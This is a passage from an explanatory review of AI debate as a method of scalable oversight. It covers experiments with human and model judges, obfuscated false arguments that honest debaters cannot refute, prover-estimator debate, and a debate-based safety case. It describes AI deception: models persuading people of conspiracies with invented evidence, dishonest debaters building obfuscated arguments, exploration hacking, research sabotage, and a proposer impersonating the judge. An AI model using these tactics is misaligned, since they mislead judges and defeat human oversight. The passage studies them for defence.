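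The improvement among people with a mistaken general belief is not statistically significant, although they account for 11 of the 15 additional correct answers. With only 45 people in this group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate helps a mixed group of judges, but only suggestive evidence that it corrects those who start with a mistaken belief. Even after the debate, 25 of the 45 chose the false statement.

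The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also low. With 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy in final accuracy is uncertain too. Groups of this size would differ that much by chance about one time in four, and the consultancy group had started ten points higher. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

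The researchers required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, so that the two sides would not drift toward the same position. This made the dishonest debater's task harder. In the debate about American policy, it had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could point to Concorde. A debater free to choose its strategy could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the policy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that fixed statements test debate in the average case, not against the most misleading claim a debater could find.

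The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them. For example, the key lists as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Another condition tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to a different statement about the same technology. Judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as when asked about the debated statement itself, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

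### Several judges instead of one

The researchers also formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both improvements remained statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.028).

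Part of this gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three judges is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

When individual accuracy rises from 45 to 60 percent, the accuracy of group votes rises from about 43 to 65 percent. In the experiment, the same people's answers improved by 13 points when counted individually and by 19 points when counted as votes. Voting can add to an improvement that debate has produced, but it would lower accuracy if most judges were still wrong after the debate.

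Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. When judges talked in small chat groups with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, but the change was not significant.

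### Model judges with an assigned belief

Model judges usually had the facts already, so Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into the judges' instructions to imitate people with different beliefs. With these instructions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8 to 60.9 percent (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3 to 60.1 percent (p < 0.001). The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly.

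The average for Claude Sonnet 4 combines changes in opposite directions. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when its instructions gave it a correct belief, but lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when they gave it a mistaken one. Consultancy had the opposite effects, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with a correct belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent with a mistaken one. A judge that tends to accept whatever a lone consultant argues would produce this pattern.

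Three small open models became less accurate after debates even when their instructions contained no belief. The decline was significant only for Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Panels of models did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent (p = 0.022). Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels that did not need a consensus, minority copies with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. But in panels of seven judges that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006).

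A belief assigned to a model in a prompt is a poor imitation of a person's belief. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept choosing the false statement may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective instead of resisting the evidence.

### Strong opinions about COVID-19

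In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debate about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, or a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. The judges could question the models, which could cite reference sources.

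| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The study's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are how much higher final accuracy was after debate than after consultancy. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics somewhat more accurate. The gap among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2), and neither was a test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two formats (p = 0.13).

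Before any argument, the sceptics judged 62.0 percent of the debated claims correctly, only slightly less than the 64.2 percent for mainstream judges. Someone who trusts masks can still be wrong about how well a homemade one works. The study is therefore a better test of debate among people with strong opinions than among people who are wrong. Each format had 448 sessions, but they all came from the same 68 people, so the results are less precise than 448 independent sessions would give.

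The two studies agree more closely when judges who started out right are separated from those who started out wrong.

| Study and format | Right judges who switched to wrong | Wrong judges who switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |

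Adding an opposing debater made little difference to how many judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but it greatly reduced how many switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer remained hard to correct. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a third of the judges who were wrong and at least 70 percent confident changed their minds after a debate, compared with 42 percent after consultancy. The difference was not statistically significant.

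Neither experiment with people let a debater tailor its arguments to the judge's beliefs. Rahman and colleagues tried this with model judges that role-played the human participants. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3 percent when they did not. But both debaters had the profile, and neither had been trained to exploit it.

### Trusting the model under review

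A judge can also get a mistaken belief from the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

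People with GPT-4's suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, and people without them 74 percent. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 percent. On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But specialists judged that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39 percent of its suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the error.

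A smaller experiment by the same researchers came closer to debate. Its 192 participants chatted with a model about four questions, and half first read one argument for each answer. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), chatting increased the odds that participants gave the model's preferred answer to about five times their original level without the arguments, and to about three times with them. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Reading opposing arguments can therefore reduce trust in a model whether it is right or wrong, and this model was right three times out of four.

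Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which an assistant had raised people's scores. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy raises scores but catches none of the assistant's errors on questions the person cannot answer.

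### Persuasion without an opponent

If true claims were naturally more convincing, a judge would be fairly safe even with a single adviser. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this premise on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to either promote or debunk it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

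A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. For neither version did the two effects differ significantly in size. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. Debunking produced more very large changes than promotion did. With GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 percent after promotion.

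These participants were undecided by design, which may have affected the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Arguing for the right answer made models only about one point more successful with people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more successful with people who were 90 percent confident, mainly because those who were confident and right resisted persuasion. Confident people who were wrong were still easy to correct, at least when nobody was defending their mistake.

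The truth thus gives little protection to an undecided person who hears only one side. But these conversations did not test Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nobody in them was trying to refute one. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing it in the corrections that followed. A second model rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This was an easy case for the honest side, because participants had already learned that the first model might have deceived them, and the first model could not reply.

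Requiring accuracy also shifted the balance toward debunking. When GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The quote tool in the story experiments imposed a similar limit on dishonest debaters. Even with such limits, a model can mislead with true statements taken out of context, and even the promotional conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief.

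Rahman and colleagues' results indicate that facing an opponent makes both sides less persuasive, but weakens the dishonest side much more. A lone consultant arguing for the correct verdict persuaded 78 percent of the mainstream judges who had started out wrong, and one arguing for an incorrect verdict persuaded 61 percent of those who had started out right. In debates, these figures fell to 43 and 13 percent. The debaters were ordinary copies of GPT-4o working from a prompt, and a model trained to defend what a judge already believes might lose less of its persuasiveness when opposed.

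## Dishonest strategies an honest opponent may be unable to answer

When human judges chose the wrong answer in debates about a story, the honest debater had often missed a quotation that would have settled the question, so a better debater might have won. Barnes and Christiano described false arguments that even a better debater may be unable to answer, because finding the mistake would take more computation than either side has. If such arguments are common, an advantage for honesty measured with today's debaters could disappear once training makes debaters good enough to find these arguments. Theorists have since designed debates in which such arguments should not help a dishonest debater win, but the guarantees rest on demanding assumptions.

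### How the problem appeared in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano began by fixing the rules of debate. Their debaters argued about physics problems before lay judges, each of whom had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly. Dishonest debaters could evade questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then debate one of them. They could also use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer instead.

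One strategy still worked after all these repairs. The dishonest debater presented a long argument in which every step looked plausible and nearly every step was true. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but could not say where the argument went wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The only evident way to find the flaw was to check every step.

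In one strategy, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support the false answer easily.

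These debates show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments win. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, according to a reply in the comments on their post.

### One false step among a hundred

Suppose, as a simple example, that a number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a divisor, other than 1, that is no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the candidates up to the square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Only the claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false, and the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which range that is.

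In the prime-counting debate that illustrated the 2018 proposal, Bob won because he always knew which half of the range contained Alice's error. Here the honest debater can only guess where the flaw is. A single random check finds it 1 percent of the time, and ten different checks find it 10 percent of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument is no better, because narrowing 128 steps down to the false one takes seven correct guesses in a row, a 1 in 128 chance.

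A judge cannot reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. Suppose the judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. If the judge checks a random step and finds it true, the probability that the argument is sound rises to only 1 / (1 + 0.99), or 50.3 percent. After 50 true steps it is 67 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 95 checks. By then the judge has read almost the entire argument, so the debate has saved very little work.

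The honest arguments about physics had the same weakness. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two examples, which were long and depended on many steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. A reader suggested that an honest debater could always expose an obfuscated argument this way, by starting a debate about what kind of argument it is. The reply was that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to convey. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach will become messy but be unable to justify this to a lay judge.

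A version in formal logic shows that the method does not depend on factoring. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second assertion is false exactly when A is true. One of the two assertions is therefore false, and anyone who cannot determine whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can then split each assertion again in a similar way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one of them false, so after seven rounds there are 128 assertions, each with less than a 1 percent chance of being the false one.

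The problem also weakens the mathematical case for debate in the 2018 proposal, which covered questions in the class PSPACE but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only answers to questions in MA, a class thought to be much smaller. For these questions, a debater can write out an entire proof and a judge can check it with the help of random choices.

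### Why the experiments could have missed it

A measured truth advantage is an average over the lies that the debaters in the experiment told. Suppose a model wins 20 percent of the debates in which it tells ordinary lies, but would win 60 percent with an obfuscated argument it has never tried. The experiment would make lying look ineffective. If the model later finds the obfuscated argument during training, the reward will reinforce it until the model uses it regularly. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training rewards any argument that survives the opponent's objections.

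Most of the experiments gave debaters little opportunity to use this strategy. Khan and colleagues' debates were short, and a quotation could settle many of the questions. In the debates that Arnesen and colleagues used for training, rebuttals contributed almost nothing, so the result is little evidence of whether an honest debater can find a flaw in a long argument. Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to plant a subtle mistake, but the proposer had to know about the mistake. The spurious critiques in the 2026 training runs are a different problem, since a debater with a correct solution can answer an invented objection by showing the mathematics.

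Irving, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, wrote in an online discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to elicit such arguments. Until such tests exist, a debate experiment that finds no obfuscated arguments is weak evidence that training would not produce them.

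### Writing out the entire argument

An obfuscated argument works because the debate covers only a few of its steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. Debaters write out the full argument for their claims in steps that a person could judge, instead of splitting a question into smaller and smaller parts. The opponent can go through the argument and point to a false step. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win.

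In the factoring example, the dishonest debater would have to rule out divisors in every range one candidate at a time, and there are far too many candidates to write down. The honest debater needs only the steps of the fast test and a proof that the test works.

This approach can require very long arguments. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that even when the AI's own reasoning is short, a version that a person can judge may be far too long to produce. If the AI needs 1,000 steps and the length of the human-judgeable version grows with the cube of that number, the debater has to write a billion steps.

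Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson can check at every step. There may be no such argument for some of what an AI system knows.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol still splits up the argument but changes who has to locate an error. A prover, Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim further, Bob estimates the new subclaims, and this repeats until the last round, when a person settles a question small enough for a human to answer.

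Suppose Bob has given the chosen subclaim the probability p. Let a be 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. Apart from a weight that grows from round to round, her reward is

a(v − p),

where v is 1 if the subclaim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round, human judgment decides v. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, drawn at random according to his probabilities, so Alice earns a reward when Bob contradicts himself. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn from Bob's initial estimate.

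Bob can now deal with the false claim that the number is prime. He is sure from the fast test that it isn't, but he doesn't know which of Alice's 100 ranges contains the divisor. He therefore gives each of her claims a 99 percent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with the number not being prime, so Alice cannot catch him in a contradiction. If she picks a range and says that 99 percent is too low, then once the truth about that range is revealed, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says that 99 percent is too high.

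Alice could gain only if she knew more than Bob about where the divisor is. The proof rules this out by giving Bob's strategy access to Alice's. It builds his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, until she no longer can. Alice therefore gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can locate, whereas in the older form of recursive debate, the honest side lost if nobody could find the flaw.

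### Stable arguments and fragile ones

The rules also hinder an honest prover, because Bob can dismiss a sound argument by doubting many of its parts slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When ρ is small, modest doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

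Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If 15 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 60 has a 25 percent chance of being wrong and the claim certainly fails, so ρ is 4. The chain of 100 steps is much more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, the conclusion always fails even though each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

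The prover needs to find only one stable argument for a true answer, even if many others are fragile. If it can find only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects the true answer because it cannot distinguish these arguments from obfuscated ones. The second assumption is that the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend.

Let d be the number of times the argument can be divided. If both assumptions hold, a truthful prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

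P(correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. This limit holds even for fragile arguments. A prover that is right 60 percent of the time therefore earns less than one that is always right, provided that η is small enough. Developers could also use the prover's average reward to tell whether training had worked, without an answer key, as long as they had a good enough estimator.

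The guarantee is demanding. With ρ = 4 and five divisions, the truthful prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, while the last round alone can change the reward by as much as 1. η has to be below about 0.0001 to distinguish a prover that is always right from one that is right 60 percent of the time. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is then at least 100 million. The bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each division can have only a few subclaims. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained model may need much less, but they do not establish that the method is practical.

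The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Neither protocol was used in the debate training at Anthropic, New York University and Google DeepMind, or in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Training may also fail to find the estimator that the theorem guarantees, as Guan and Hou's results in a related game suggest. If Bob's probabilities are poor, Alice can earn rewards from his mistakes without telling the truth.

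### What an experiment would have to establish

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The one in this paper covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it through prover–estimator debate and has to show that its error rate stays below a limit, ε, and that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. Training continues while the agent is in use, so that its behaviour doesn't drift.

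One requirement for Buhl and colleagues is that both debaters play close to their best, in an approximate global equilibrium where neither could do much better with any other strategy. When rewards stop rising, training has probably reached a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy slightly. The plateau that proposers and critics reached in Google DeepMind's 2026 training could therefore mean that they were playing well or that training had become stuck.

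A model might also deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward so that training will not reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They also suggest using best-of-N sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much improvement a debater ought to have found. They do not yet know how to reliably guarantee good exploration and call this a major gap.

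More exploration helps only if the reward is reliable. Exploration led the lone proposer at Google DeepMind to impersonate the judge, which lowered its accuracy. Experiments that test exploration therefore need to test the judge as well.

Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, do not think current techniques could support a strong safety case of this kind, but they expect further research to improve it considerably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, expects much less. *Transcript*, by gustaf (2026), records a debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky suspected that current human institutions, and any that closely resemble them, cannot achieve superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. The dispute matters here because a proof about a debate protocol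 is useful only if some institution can check that its assumptions hold for a system more capable than its own staff. The agent in the safety case is only slightly superhuman, so even a successful case would leave much of Yudkowsky's objection unanswered.

The remaining requirement is that the judge's mistakes be random rather than systematic. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run. If a judge is wrong 30 percent of the time for no consistent reason, true answers still earn more reward than false ones. But if a judge is right on 95 percent of questions and reliably prefers a falsehood on the other 5 percent, training will teach the model to give the false answer on those questions, and longer training will reinforce this.

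Buhl and colleagues would estimate these systematic errors with trial debates on questions whose answers are known, such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and that it is unclear how small the errors must be. When a model replaces human judges during training, the developer also has to show that the model imitates them faithfully. They suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to judge badly. Cross-examination would help against a debater that uses a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere, but prover–estimator debate does not include it.

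Buhl and colleagues propose holding several separate debates on each of the agent's finished research papers and using a paper only if it passes all of them. If a judge overlooks a false result at random in 20% of debates, the chance of overlooking it in five independent debates is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the judge has a bias that favors the result in every debate, the result may pass all five.
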